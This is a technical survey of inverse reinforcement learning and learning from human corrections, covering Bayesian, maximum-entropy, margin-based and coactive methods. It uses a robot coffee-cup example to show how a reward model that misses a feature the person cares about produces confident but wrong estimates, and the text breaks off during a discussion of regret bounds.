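# Inverse Reward Design and Learning from Human Corrections: Methods That Assume the Robot's Reward Model Can Explain the Human

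## Inferring an objective from behaviour, and the assumption behind it

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores each outcome, and searches for behaviour that scores well. The inverse problem is to find a reward function that would explain behaviour already observed. Roboticists use it to let a robot infer what a person wants from a demonstration, a push on its arm, or a reward function someone wrote by hand for a slightly different task.

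Researchers infer reward functions from behaviour because people find them hard to write. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and the number of lane changes. Both could drive, but neither believed he could write down the weights for these factors. They added that, in practice, engineers adjust a reward function by hand until the behaviour looks right. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, described control engineers doing the same, trying one performance criterion after another until something "good" came out.

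*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee from the top of a cabinet down to a table while a person sits nearby. Suppose the robot's software measures only the length of the arm's path and the height of the cup above the table. The person cares about both, but she also wants the cup to stay upright, and the software doesn't measure tilt. When she takes hold of the arm and steers it along a path that keeps the coffee in the cup, the robot has to explain her path in terms of length and height alone.

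### Trajectories, features and weights

A trajectory, written ξ, is the whole sequence of states that the arm passes through between start and finish. A feature is a measurable property of a trajectory, such as height above the table. The software adds up each feature along the trajectory and collects the totals in a vector Φ(ξ). The reward is then a weighted sum of the totals:

R(ξ; θ) = θ·Φ(ξ) = θ_length × Φ_length(ξ) + θ_height × Φ_height(ξ)

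The weights θ set how much each feature counts. Someone who dislikes long paths has a negative weight on length. The person's true weights are θ*, and the robot's estimate of them is θ̂.

The hypothesis space, Θ, is the set of reward functions that the robot can represent. In the example, it contains infinitely many reward functions, one for each pair of numbers for length and height, but none of them includes tilt. If two trajectories have the same length and height, every θ gives them the same reward, even if the robot pours the coffee on the floor in one of them.

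Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) argue in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that the problem extends beyond crude, hand-picked features. A designer who chooses any class of functions, including neural networks, implicitly assumes that some function in the class matches what the person wants, but any such model could fail to capture the motive behind some human action.

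### A person who chooses imperfectly

To learn about θ from behaviour, the robot needs a rule that connects the two. It could assume that the person always takes the best available path, but people guiding a heavy arm with many joints rarely manage that. The usual substitute is the Boltzmann model, which also appears in cognitive science as a description of human decisions and has a justification in the principle of maximum entropy. Under this model a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its reward:

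P(ξ | θ, β) = exp(β θ·Φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(β θ·Φ(ξ′))

The sum in the denominator runs over every ξ′ in the choice set Ξ, the options the robot believes she was choosing among. With a continuum of options, the sum becomes an integral. The coefficient β sets how closely the robot expects her to follow her reward. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β goes to infinity she always picks the best option.

Suppose that two paths lead to the table. In units that keep the numbers round, the high path goes straight across, with length 1.0 and total height 0.6. The low path drops first and then runs close above the tabletop, with length 1.4 and total height 0.2. Let the weights be −1 on length and −2 on height. The high path earns −1.0 − 1.2 = −2.2 and the low path earns −1.4 − 0.4 = −1.8, so the low path is better by 0.4. With two options only this difference matters, and the formula reduces to

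P(low path) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4β))

With β = 1 she takes the low path 60% of the time, with β = 5 about 88%, and with β = 20 almost always. Under this model, a mistake is therefore less likely the more reward it loses.

Doubling all the weights and halving β leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the size of β is meaningful only once the scale of θ is fixed. Bobu and colleagues fix the scale by considering only weight vectors of length one.

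### From a choice to an estimate

The robot now runs the model backwards with Bayes' rule. It begins with a prior P(θ), the probability it gives each set of weights before it sees her do anything. After she takes trajectory ξ it computes the posterior, the revised probability:

P(θ | ξ) = P(ξ | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(ξ | θ′) P(θ′)

Here the sum runs over all the weights θ′ in the hypothesis space. A simple example has only two hypotheses. The height hypothesis has the weights already used, −1 on length and −2 on height. The length hypothesis swaps them, which makes the low path worse than the high one by 0.4. With β = 5 and a prior of one half on each hypothesis, the probability that she takes the low path is 0.88 under the height hypothesis and 0.12 under the length hypothesis. If she takes it, the posterior for the height hypothesis is therefore 88%. If she takes it again, the posterior rises to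 98%.

Keeping a probability for every possible θ takes a lot of computation when the weights are continuous, and the robot has little time for it while a person is pushing on its arm. Many methods therefore keep only the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the most probable value of θ given the prior and the data. Losey and colleagues make this approximation so that their robot can revise its plan during a task.

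### What has to be true for this to work

Write R* for the reward function the person really has. The calculation is sound if three conditions hold:

1. Her reward is in the hypothesis space: some θ* in Θ satisfies R*(ξ) = θ*·Φ(ξ) for every trajectory ξ.
2. She chooses as the Boltzmann model says, with probability proportional to exp(β R*(ξ)) and with the β that the robot uses.
3. She chooses from Ξ, the options that the robot supposes she had.

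Any one of these can fail while the other two hold, and the damage looks different in each case.

The coffee cup example violates the condition on her reward because she cares about tilt, which the robot doesn't measure. Suppose the length hypothesis describes her preferences exactly apart from tilt, so she would otherwise prefer the short, high path. But the high path forces the wrist to turn and tips the cup, so she takes the low one every time. The robot's posterior for the height hypothesis rises to 88% after her first choice, 98% after the second, and above 99.99% after the fifth. The robot has missed tilt and has also learned the wrong trade-off between length and height, the two features it can measure. In another kitchen, where the low path tips the cup, the robot will still take the low path, nearly certain that she prefers it.

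If the robot has a tilt feature, her reward is in the space, but her choices may still depart from the Boltzmann model. Suppose she pulls the cup down towards the table, and her grip turns the wrist as she pulls. Losey and colleagues report that such corrections are a practical problem, because people handling a many-jointed arm change features they meant to leave alone. The Boltzmann model allows for errors, but only ones that become less likely the more they reduce her reward. A habitual twist of the wrist may reduce her reward a good deal and still happen on every pull, and after ten pulls the robot has counted ten pieces of evidence that she likes a tilted cup. A wrong value of β does less harm. If she follows β = 1 and the robot assumes β = 5, one choice of the low path should raise the probability of the height hypothesis to 60%, but the robot raises it to 88%.

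The choice set is the easiest of the three to overlook because it appears only in a denominator. Suppose the robot believes she could also have taken a third path, close to the tabletop, with length 1.4 and total height 0.1, but she never thought of it. She takes the low path as before, yet the posterior for the height hypothesis falls from 88% to 72%, because the robot would expect a person who minded height that much to take the tabletop path often.

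In a real system, the choice set is every trajectory the arm could follow, which is impossible to sum over, so the designer has to approximate it. Bobu and colleagues used 1,500 trajectories as the alternatives. They drew weights at random and used a standard trajectory optimiser to find a good path for each draw. They concede that no theory justifies this sampling scheme but report that it works well in practice. Every sampled path is good by the robot's own measures, so a path that is good for some reason the robot cannot measure may have nothing like it among the 1,500.

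### Why being uncertain about θ does not help

A robot can keep the whole posterior and act cautiously while the posterior is spread out. This helps when the robot has seen too little to choose between its hypotheses, but not when all of them are wrong, because the posterior probabilities add up to one whether or not any hypothesis is right.

Suppose the third path is instead a detour with length 2.0 and total height 0.7 that keeps the cup level all the way. It is both longer and higher than the original two, so neither hypothesis gives her a reason to take it. With β = 5, the detour has a probability of about 1 in 3,400 under the height hypothesis and about 1 in 41,000 under the length hypothesis. If she takes it, Bayes' rule compares these two small probabilities and gives the height hypothesis a posterior of 92%, even though she chose the highest path available. That is more than the 88%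 it received when it predicted her choice well.

The division in Bayes' rule causes this. If her behaviour were a thousand times less likely under every hypothesis, the numerator and the denominator would both shrink by a factor of a thousand and the posterior would be the same. The denominator measures how well the whole hypothesis space predicted her behaviour, so a low value can signal that something is wrong, but the division removes that signal from the posterior. Bobu and colleagues argue that methods that track uncertainty still only try to identify the correct hypothesis, when they should also check whether any hypothesis is correct. Their remedy is to infer β together with θ, so that a low β for every θ signals an input the robot cannot explain.

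The other obvious remedy is to enlarge the hypothesis space, but this can lead the robot to a false conclusion. If the two weights can be positive as well as negative, the robot can explain the detour by concluding that she likes long, high paths, which fits her behaviour very well but is wrong. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their own method. The more expressive the space, the more easily a wrong reward, with a little noise, passes for the right one, and exposing the error takes much more human input.

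### Where the idea came from

Control theorists were the first to study the inverse problem. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, used an optimal policy and the problem's constraints to recover the criterion behind the policy in some simple cases. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked for all the performance criteria under which a given control law is optimal, and gave a complete analysis for linear systems with one control variable and quadratic losses. Obermayer and Muckler applied Kalman's question to people, using published mathematical models of human operators at manual controls to investigate what an operator might be optimising. Their data were inconclusive, and they warned that a free choice of loss function can make any control system "optimal", including an unstable one. Kreindler and Jameson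 (1972) later proved that every linear system whose feedback has no dynamics of its own is optimal for some quadratic criterion, provided the criterion may include a term that multiplies state by control. So whether a reward "explains" a behaviour depends heavily on which rewards one considers.

The name and the modern form of the problem come from machine learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of reward functions that make an observed policy optimal. They found that this set is usually large and includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally good. To choose among these rewards, they preferred those under which the observed policy outperforms its alternatives by as much as possible.

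Abbeel and Ng then showed that a robot often does not need to know the true reward. They assumed an expert who tries to maximise θ*·Φ, "without necessarily succeeding", and looked for a policy whose average feature totals match the expert's. If the two vectors of totals are within ε of each other, the two policies differ in reward by at most ε under any weights of bounded size, including θ*.

They also considered an expert whose reward lies partly outside the span of the features, with a residual term making up the difference. The robot then does worse than the expert by at most an amount proportional to the largest value of that residual. This bound is reassuring when the missing feature is minor. In the coffee cup example, though, the residual captures how much the person cares about keeping the cup upright, so the bound permits a large loss.

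Later researchers widened the range of human behaviour that counts as evidence. Hadfield-Menell, Abbeel and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, for instance, treated a designer's written reward function as an observation about what the designer wants. The main methods differ first of all in what the person supplies:

| Method | What the human supplies | What the robot infers |
|---|---|---|
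| Maximum-entropy and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | Complete demonstrations of the task | One set of weights, or a posterior over weights |
| Maximum margin planning | Demonstrations | Weights that score the demonstration above the alternatives |
| Coactive learning | A plan somewhat better than the robot's | A small change to the weights |
| Learning from physical corrections | Pushes on the arm during the task | New weights for the rest of the task |
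| Inverse reward design | A proxy reward, and the setting she wrote it for | A posterior over her true reward |
| Confidence estimation | Demonstrations or pushes | Weights, and how well any weights explain her |
| Feature learning | Input that teaches a missing feature | The new feature, and then its weight |

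## Demonstrations: maximum-entropy and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (2007) and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (2008) turned the Boltzmann model into working algorithms for learning from complete demonstrations. The Bayesian method computes a posterior over reward functions, while the maximum-entropy method finds the one set of weights that makes the demonstrations most probable. The Bayesian method also treats each of the person's actions as a separate choice, whereas the maximum-entropy method treats a whole path as one choice.

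### A posterior over rewards

Many reward functions explain the same behaviour, so Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the answer should be a probability distribution over rewards. They modelled the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Every state s has a reward R(s). Q*(s, a; R) is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The expert picks an action with probability

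P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a; R)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′; R))

where the sum runs over the actions a′ available in s. This is the Boltzmann model applied to one step at a time. (Ramachandran and Amir treat the denominator as a constant, although it depends on R. Later papers write it out.)

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is trying to collect reward, not experimenting, and that she follows a fixed policy, so her behaviour in a given state does not change with time. The probability of a demonstration is then the product of the probabilities of its actions, and multiplying by the prior gives the posterior up to a constant. A designer can use the prior to encode what she knows. If most states have negligible reward, a Gaussian or Laplace prior centred on zero is suitable. For adventure games set in a dungeon, they used a prior under which neighbouring states tend to have related rewards,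 since a locked door stops mattering once the player has the treasure.

The posterior has no simple formula, and evaluating it at a single R means solving the planning problem for that R. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, walks randomly over a grid of reward vectors. At each step it proposes a neighbouring vector and checks whether the current policy is still optimal for it. If not, it updates the policy, which usually takes only a few iterations. It then accepts the move with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two posterior values. The average of the vectors it visits estimates the posterior mean.

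The mean is useful because, as the same paper proves, the optimal policy for the mean reward loses the least reward on average over the posterior. The value of any fixed policy is linear in R, so its average value over many rewards equals its value under the average reward.

Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect simulated expert. One stopped learning slightly before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. The posterior mean was closer to the true reward than the estimate from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and it led to better policies. But each state had its own reward parameter in these tests, so the reward model could not be missing a feature.

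### Whole paths and maximum entropy

Abbeel and Ng had looked for a policy whose average feature totals match the expert's, but usually many policies do. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) considered all the distributions P(ξ) over paths ξ that match the expert's averages and chose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ξ) log P(ξ). Any other distribution would favour some paths over others without a basis in the features.

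Constrained maximisation gives the form of this distribution. Attach a multiplier to each constraint: one number θ_i for each feature average that has to match, and a number λ for the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ξ) to zero gives

−log P(ξ) − 1 + θ·Φ(ξ) + λ = 0

so P(ξ) is proportional to exp(θ·Φ(ξ)). This is the Boltzmann model with β = 1, which costs nothing while the scale of θ is free. The reward weights are the multipliers. Nothing in the derivation requires the person to have a reward at all. The weights are whatever numbers make the averages come out right, and that will matter when a feature is missing.

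The derivation is exact when each action has only one possible outcome. For uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that assumes chance has only a limited effect on behaviour.

The maximum-entropy model treats a whole path as one choice, so it can give different probabilities from a model that chooses action by action. Suppose three routes of equal reward lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. In the action-by-action model, the driver first picks between two equally good roads, so the separate route gets one half and the other two get a quarter each. The action-by-action probabilities can differ again on the return trip. Ziebart and colleagues object that in this model two policies with the same reward can have different probabilities, and the best policy may not be the most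 probable.

### The gradient

Let Φ̄ be the average of the feature totals over the demonstrations. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

L(θ) = θ·Φ̄ − log Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·Φ(ξ))

The first term has the derivative Φ̄. The derivative of log Z is

(1/Z(θ)) Σ Φ(ξ) exp(θ·Φ(ξ)) = Σ P(ξ | θ) Φ(ξ)

which is the average of the features when paths follow the model with the current weights. Writing this average as E_θ[Φ],

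∇L(θ) = Φ̄ − E_θ[Φ]

The gradient is the average feature values in the demonstrations minus the average predicted under the current θ. If the demonstrations are higher above the table than the model predicts, the weight on height goes up. At the maximum, the two averages are equal.

The second derivative of L is minus the covariance matrix of the features, so L is concave and any local maximum is also a global maximum. However, L may have no maximum at any finite θ. For example, if the person always takes the highest path available, increasing the weight on height always improves the fit slightly, so θ keeps growing unless a prior or a limit on the weights stops it.

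To compute E_θ[Φ], the robot needs the expected number of visits to each state. Listing every path is impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues instead worked backwards from the goal to get the probability of each action in each state, then forwards from the start to add up the visits. These calculations don't work for a robot arm moving through continuous space, so methods that learn from pushes replace E_θ[Φ] with the features of a single trajectory, which gives the feature-difference update.

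### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues developed maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to model drivers. They collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and matched them to a road network of over 300,000 segments. They described each route with 22 features, which counted the miles on each kind of road and the number of each kind of turn. After discarding trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on 7,403 trips. The models predicted each trip's route from its start and end points.

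| Model | Average share of route distance predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, nothing learned | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action by action | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-entropy model predicted routes significantly better than the others, though its lead over the action-by-action model was small, and simply assuming that drivers take the fastest route achieved most of its accuracy. Its lead was larger when measured by probability. On a logarithmic average, it gave the drivers' actual routes nearly three times the probability that the action-by-action model did. For speed, the authors limited the choice set to reasonably good paths. The study was the largest application of inverse reinforcement learning they knew of at the time. It tested prediction on roads like those in the training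 data, where a model can do well even if its weights differ from the drivers' own.

### Earlier methods as MAP estimates

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that several methods which do not look Bayesian compute a MAP estimate. Each method scores how well a reward fits the behaviour and has some way of preferring one reward to another. Choi and Kim turn the score into a likelihood and the preference into a prior. With X for the demonstrations and f for the score,

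log P(θ | X) = β f(X; θ) + log P(θ) + constant

In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, f is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations under the maximum-entropy model, and the prior is flat. A flat prior adds the same constant for every θ, so the MAP estimate equals the maximum-likelihood estimate derived above.

For the version of Ng and Russell's algorithm that works from sampled trajectories, the prior is again flat and the score is

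f(X; θ) = θ·Φ̄ − max θ·Φ(ξ)

when actions have certain outcomes. This is the reward of the demonstrations minus the reward of the best possible path. It is never positive, and it reaches zero when the demonstrations are optimal. It also reaches zero when every weight is zero, and a flat prior does nothing to exclude that answer. (Replacing the flat prior with a Gaussian one gives maximum margin planning without its loss term.) Ramachandran and Amir had already found a related correspondence for an expert whose policy is optimal and completely known, with a Laplace prior.

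Writing the methods in one form lets a designer change the prior without changing the likelihood. In a simulated grid world with 36 features, Choi and Kim combined the maximum-entropy likelihood with the Gaussian prior from which they had drawn the true weights. This reduced the distance between the estimated and true weights from 6.05 to 0.83 and the reward lost by the resulting policy from 0.33 to 0.19, but few designers will have such an accurate prior.

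Choi and Kim also argue for the MAP estimate over the posterior mean. Their example is a chain of five states with a reward of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and zero in between. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise, and the other goes straight to the left end. The expert always tries to move right. Under the optimal policy for the posterior mean, an agent at the left end stays there, because the mean includes many reward functions that contradict the demonstrations. The MAP estimate gives the correct policy. The example is consistent with Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, which concerns the average loss over all the reward functions in the posterior, whereas the chain has one particular true reward. Both results assume that the true reward is among the candidates.

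### A taste for height she does not have

Suppose now that the robot's features leave out what the person cares about. A robot arm can carry a cup along three paths, at heights 0, 1 and 2, and height is the only feature the robot measures. The lowest path turns the wrist and tips the cup, while the other two keep it level. The person cares only about tilt, so she never takes the lowest path and divides her trips equally between the other two. The average height of her paths is 1.5.

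The maximum-likelihood weight has to reproduce this average:

(e^θ + 2e^(2θ)) / (1 + e^θ + e^(2θ)) = 1.5

Substituting x for e^θ turns this into x² − x − 3 = 0, so x is about 2.30 and θ is about 0.83. Gradient ascent approaches the same θ. At θ = 0, the average height under the model is 1 and the gradient is 0.5, so a step size of 1 moves θ to 0.50. The next two steps move it to 0.68 and 0.76.

| Height of path | Cup | Her choices | Model with θ = 0.83 | Model with θ = 0 |
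|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tips | 0% | 12% | 33% |
| 1 | Level | 50% | 27% | 33% |
| 2 | Level | 50% | 62% | 33% |

The robot has wrongly inferred that she prefers higher paths. This error does no harm here, because the highest path also keeps the cup level. But if we add a fourth path, at height 3, that tips the cup, the robot will prefer it to every path she used.

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for matched feature averages does not apply here, because her reward depends on tilt. A robot that draws its paths from the fitted model matches her average height exactly but still tips the cup on 12% of its trips.

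The likelihood depends on the demonstrations only through their number and Φ̄. Someone who took the highest path three times out of four and the lowest path otherwise would also average 1.5, and the robot would get the same θ and posterior for her. The record shows that the actual demonstrator never took the lowest path, which would expose the error, but this has no effect on the fit.

The size of the error depends on how the missing feature correlates with the measured one. If the middle path tipped the cup instead, she would split her trips between heights 0 and 2, her average would be 1, and the fitted weight would be zero, which is correct. The error also depends on the likelihood. Ng and Russell's score gives zero in the original example too, but only because no other weight makes her mixture of paths optimal. It would also give zero for a person with a mild preference for height who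 sometimes took a lower path.

### What more demonstrations do

The robot in the coffee cup example grew more certain of a wrong answer with every choice it saw. Which wrong answer a posterior settles on depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a hypothesis predicts the person. If she takes path ξ with true frequency p(ξ),

D(p ‖ θ) = Σ p(ξ) log [p(ξ) / P(ξ | θ)]

The divergence D(p ‖ θ) is zero if hypothesis θ gives her exact frequencies and positive otherwise. Each new demonstration adds log P(ξ | θ) − log P(ξ | θ′) to the log odds of θ against θ′. Over n independent demonstrations, these terms add up to about n times the difference D(p ‖ θ′) − D(p ‖ θ). The odds favouring the hypothesis with the smaller divergence therefore grow exponentially with n, even if neither hypothesis is true.

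In the three-path example, D is 0.41 for θ = 0 and 0.21 for θ = 0.83. Her true weight on height is zero, but a model without tilt predicts her choices worse with that weight than with the false one. If the robot starts with even odds between these two weights and she keeps dividing her trips equally, it gives the false weight a probability of 98% after twenty trips and over 99.99% after fifty. With a flat prior over all values of θ, the posterior after a hundred trips centres on 0.83 with a standard deviation of about 0.14, so her true weight is almost six standard deviations away.

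Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set of hypotheses that depends on the model, the prior and the true distribution of the data. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theory to very large hypothesis spaces and worked out how fast the posterior concentrates near the point of least divergence. For the maximum-entropy model, the derivative of −D with respect to θ is the person's true average features minus E_θ[Φ], so the point of least divergence is the hypothesis whose expected features match her true averages.

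The theorem of Kleijn and van der Vaart has conditions:

- The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The smallest divergence is finite, so the closest hypothesis gives some probability to everything the person does. A Boltzmann model with finite β meets this condition on a finite choice set. A model of a perfect chooser fails it at her first mistake.
- The prior puts enough probability close to the best hypothesis.
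- The hypothesis space is not too complex for the amount of data.

There are also technical conditions on the likelihood ratios, and the three-path example meets all of them. Berk (1970) found in *Consistency a Posteriori* that models with the example's exponential form are well behaved under mild assumptions.

Berk's set can contain several hypotheses, and he gave an example in which the posterior never settles among them. Something similar happens if the robot considers only θ = 0.83 and θ = −0.83, and the person, who avoids the middle path because it tilts the cup, tosses a coin to choose between the highest and lowest paths. The two hypotheses are equally far from the truth. Each trip along the high path multiplies the odds by 5.3, and each trip along the low path divides them by 5.3. A split of 55 to 45 after a hundred trips would be unremarkable, but it leaves the odds at about 17 million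 to one. Over a long enough run, the count drifts back and forth, and the robot will be nearly certain of one hypothesis and later nearly certain of the other.

Of these conditions, a working robot is most likely to break independence. A robot that has learned to carry cups high behaves differently from one that hasn't, and the person's next input will depend on the behaviour she sees. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study learners whose actions affect the data they see, and note that these actions sometimes fail to converge.

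### Recent work

Statisticians have tried to repair the posterior itself. Jewson (2026) explains in a review, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, that the posterior's width is also wrong under misspecification, since it no longer matches how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another. In the three-path example, the posterior is too wide. Its standard deviation is 0.14 after a hundred trips, while the fitted weight would vary by only about 0.10 if she repeated them. In other problems it is too narrow, or too narrow in some parts and too wide in others. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) compares the standard posterior with one designed for prediction, using a seismic imaging problem where the model places the sensors incorrectly. The standard posterior was overconfident near the sensors but had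 a wider spread than the predictive one in the central region.

A common remedy, tempering, raises the likelihood to a power w below one, so the data count for less. With w = ½, a hundred trips count as fifty. In the cup example, this widens the posterior to about 0.20 but leaves its centre at 0.83, still four standard deviations from the truth. Tempering corrects overconfidence about the closest hypothesis, but it does not make that hypothesis correct. Jewson notes that collecting more data generally does not fix misspecification either.

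Theorists have studied which wrong models of the person do harm in inverse reinforcement learning. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that the Boltzmann model is robust to many departures from it, while the assumption of perfectly optimal behaviour is robust to none. A wrong β is one of the milder errors because it only rescales the weights. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the condition that the rescaled weights must be within the size the robot allows.

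*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that if the reward function is unrestricted, the Boltzmann model can reproduce any policy that gives every action some probability. A robot that gave each of the three paths its own free reward, instead of computing rewards from features, could therefore match the person's choices arbitrarily closely. But it would learn nothing about a fourth path, and designers use features so that the robot can generalise.

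Larger models are becoming practical. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) reports the first Bayesian method trained from raw pixels. The method approximates a posterior over Q-values and computes the rewards from it, so it doesn't have to solve the planning problem again for each candidate reward. A robot that learns from camera images may learn tilt as a feature even if no designer thought of it. But the posterior still depends on the Boltzmann model of how the person chooses, and on the images containing what she reacted to.

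Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider the possibility that the dataset lacks information the demonstrators used. In their example, doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, but the dataset omits blood pressure. Standard inverse reinforcement learning may conclude that B is better and that a quarter of the doctors are making mistakes. A maximum-entropy fit would make B's reward higher than A's by log 3, or about 1.1, and a system that maximised this reward would give B to every patient.

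Their method first fits one reward to all the recorded behaviour. It then keeps that reward fixed and looks for the smallest adjustments, separate for each patient's trajectory, that would make the doctors' actions look nearly optimal. Large adjustments suggest that the data lack something important, but their size doesn't show that the missing information is blood pressure. The same choices could come from competent doctors with an unrecorded reading or from careless doctors with a complete record, and Benac and colleagues explicitly assume the former.

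## Improved plans: maximum margin planning and coactive learning

Maximum margin planning and coactive learning need only the best path under the current weights, which an ordinary planner can find, whereas Bayesian and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning need a probability for every path the person might take. Both methods then move the weights by the difference between the features of the person's path and those of the robot's. Maximum margin planning treats the person's path as correct, while coactive learning assumes only that it improves on what the robot proposed.

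### Beating every alternative by a margin

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted outdoor robots to plan routes as an expert would . Given a demonstrated path ξ_E, they look for weights that satisfy

θ·Φ(ξ_E) + ζ ≥ max [θ·Φ(ξ) + L(ξ)]

where the maximum runs over all available paths. The loss L(ξ) measures how far a path departs from the demonstration, for instance by counting the states it visits that the teacher did not. A path that strays a little must therefore score a little worse than the demonstration, and a path that strays a long way must score much worse. The slack ζ ≥ 0 allows violations at a price. The method minimises a weighted sum of the slack and ‖θ‖², because otherwise it could widen any gap just by scaling up the weights. Without the loss, weights of zero would satisfy every constraint.

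At the solution, ζ equals the amount by which the constraint would otherwise fail. Substituting it into the objective gives, for one demonstration,

c(θ) = (λ/2)‖θ‖² + max [θ·Φ(ξ) + L(ξ)] − θ·Φ(ξ_E)

where λ sets the price of large weights. This function is convex but has kinks where the maximising path changes, so Ratliff and colleagues use a subgradient, which generalises the gradient to such points. If ξ_L is the path that attains the maximum, the step is

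θ̂′ = θ̂ + α(Φ(ξ_E) − Φ(ξ_L)) − αλθ̂

This step subtracts the features of a single path, while the maximum-entropy gradient subtracts the average features over all paths. In the online version, the robot plans a path, sees the correct path or a correction to its own, and updates its weights once. Without the loss and the λ term, this step becomes the feature-difference update.

Because of the loss, the method keeps updating its weights after the robot's plan is right. In the earlier example, the high path has length 1.0 and height 0.6, and the low path has length 1.4 and height 0.2. If the person demonstrates the low path and the high path has a loss of 1, one step from zero, with α = 1 and a negligible λ, gives weights of 0.4 on length and −0.4 on height. The low path now scores higher by 0.32, but the required margin is 1, so the updates continue until the fourth step, when the gap reaches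 1.28.

In one experiment, Ratliff and colleagues trained the planner on a single path drawn on a satellite image. When the path followed a road, the planner kept to roads in another part of the map, and when the path stayed among trees, so did the planner. On laser data from a helicopter survey, they compared the method with a classifier that predicted the teacher's next move. The classifier got 70% to 85% of moves right, but its routes matched the teacher's poorly.

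Ratliff and colleagues also prove that the total loss over n online rounds grows no faster than √(n(1 + ln n)), up to a constant, so the average loss goes to zero. The proof assumes that some θ* satisfies every constraint with no slack. This assumption may fail for a robot that cannot measure tilt. If the demonstrated path ties with a spilling path on length and height, the slack must be at least the spilling path's loss. They do not claim that the weights are the teacher's real reward, only that planning with them reproduces her behaviour.

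### Learning from something slightly better

A person may not know which path is best, let alone be able to demonstrate it. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) ask her only to improve on what the system proposes. Their main example is web search. If a search engine lists documents A, B, C and D, and the user clicks on B and D, she would probably have preferred the order B, D, A, C, though there may be much better documents she never saw.

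Their algorithm, the Preference Perceptron, starts with weights of zero and repeats three steps:

1. The robot proposes the path ξ_t with the highest score θ̂_t·Φ(ξ).
2. The person returns a path ξ̄_t that she likes somewhat better.
3. The robot sets θ̂_{t+1} = θ̂_t + Φ(ξ̄_t) − Φ(ξ_t).

*Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (2011) already contained this algorithm and its main guarantee. The update is the maximum margin step with α = 1 and no loss or λ term. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) also derives it as a gradient step on a convex loss. Losey and colleagues reach a similar rule from a model in which the robot cannot observe the person's objective.

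An improvement is enough because gradient methods do not need the exact gradient. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015) point out in *Coactive Learning* that a direction whose inner product with the gradient is positive on average suffices.

### Three rounds

Suppose the person's true weights are −1 on length and −2 on height. On the first task, the robot can choose the high path, the low path or a middle path (length 1.2, height 0.4). On the second, it can choose a roundabout path (length 2.0, height 0.2) or a direct one (length 1.2, height 0.3). She prefers the low path on the first task and the direct path on the second. The robot initially scores all paths equally and happens to propose the high one.

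| Round | Robot proposes | Person returns | Feature difference (length, height) | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Middle | (0.2, −0.2) | (0.2, −0.2) |
| 2 | Roundabout | Direct | (−0.8, 0.1) | (−0.6, −0.1) |
| 3 | High | Low | (0.4, −0.4) | (−0.2, −0.5) |

After the first round, the robot has a positive weight on length, because the middle path was longer as well as lower and the update adjusts the weights for both differences. The robot therefore proposes the roundabout path, and her correction reverses the mistake. After the third round, the robot chooses her favourite path on both tasks, and the ratio of its height weight to its length weight is 2.5, against a true ratio of 2.

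### The regret bound

Regret is the reward the person loses because the robot did not propose her best path ξ*_t. Its average over T rounds is

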